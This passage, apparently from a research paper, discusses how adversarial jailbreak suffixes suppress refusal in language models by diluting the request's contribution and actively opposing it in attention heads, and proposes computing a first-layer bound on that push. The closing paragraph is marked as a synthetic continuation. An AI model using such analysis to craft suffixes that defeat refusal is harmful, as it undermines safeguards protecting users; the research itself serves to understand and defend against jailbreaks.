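| Halder and colleagues, Biroli | No | No, they count attempts | No |

Both one-layer results describe a head's output as a reduced contribution from the request plus a contribution from the added tokens. Dilution corresponds to the first part and active opposition to the second, but neither result shows which matters more in a real attack.

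Researchers could calculate this directly in the first layer, because a suffix token's key and value there depend only on the token and its position, and the template token's query does not depend on the suffix's content. For each head, they should be able to work out how far the best choice of 20 real tokens could push the output against refusal, and how much of that push comes from dilution. Many of Yin and colleagues' compromised heads are in the first few layers, so this calculation would cover some of the heads that matter. If real suffixes came close to the limit, the first layer would explain part of their effect. If they fell far short, most of the effect would have to arise in later layers, where none of these limits apply.
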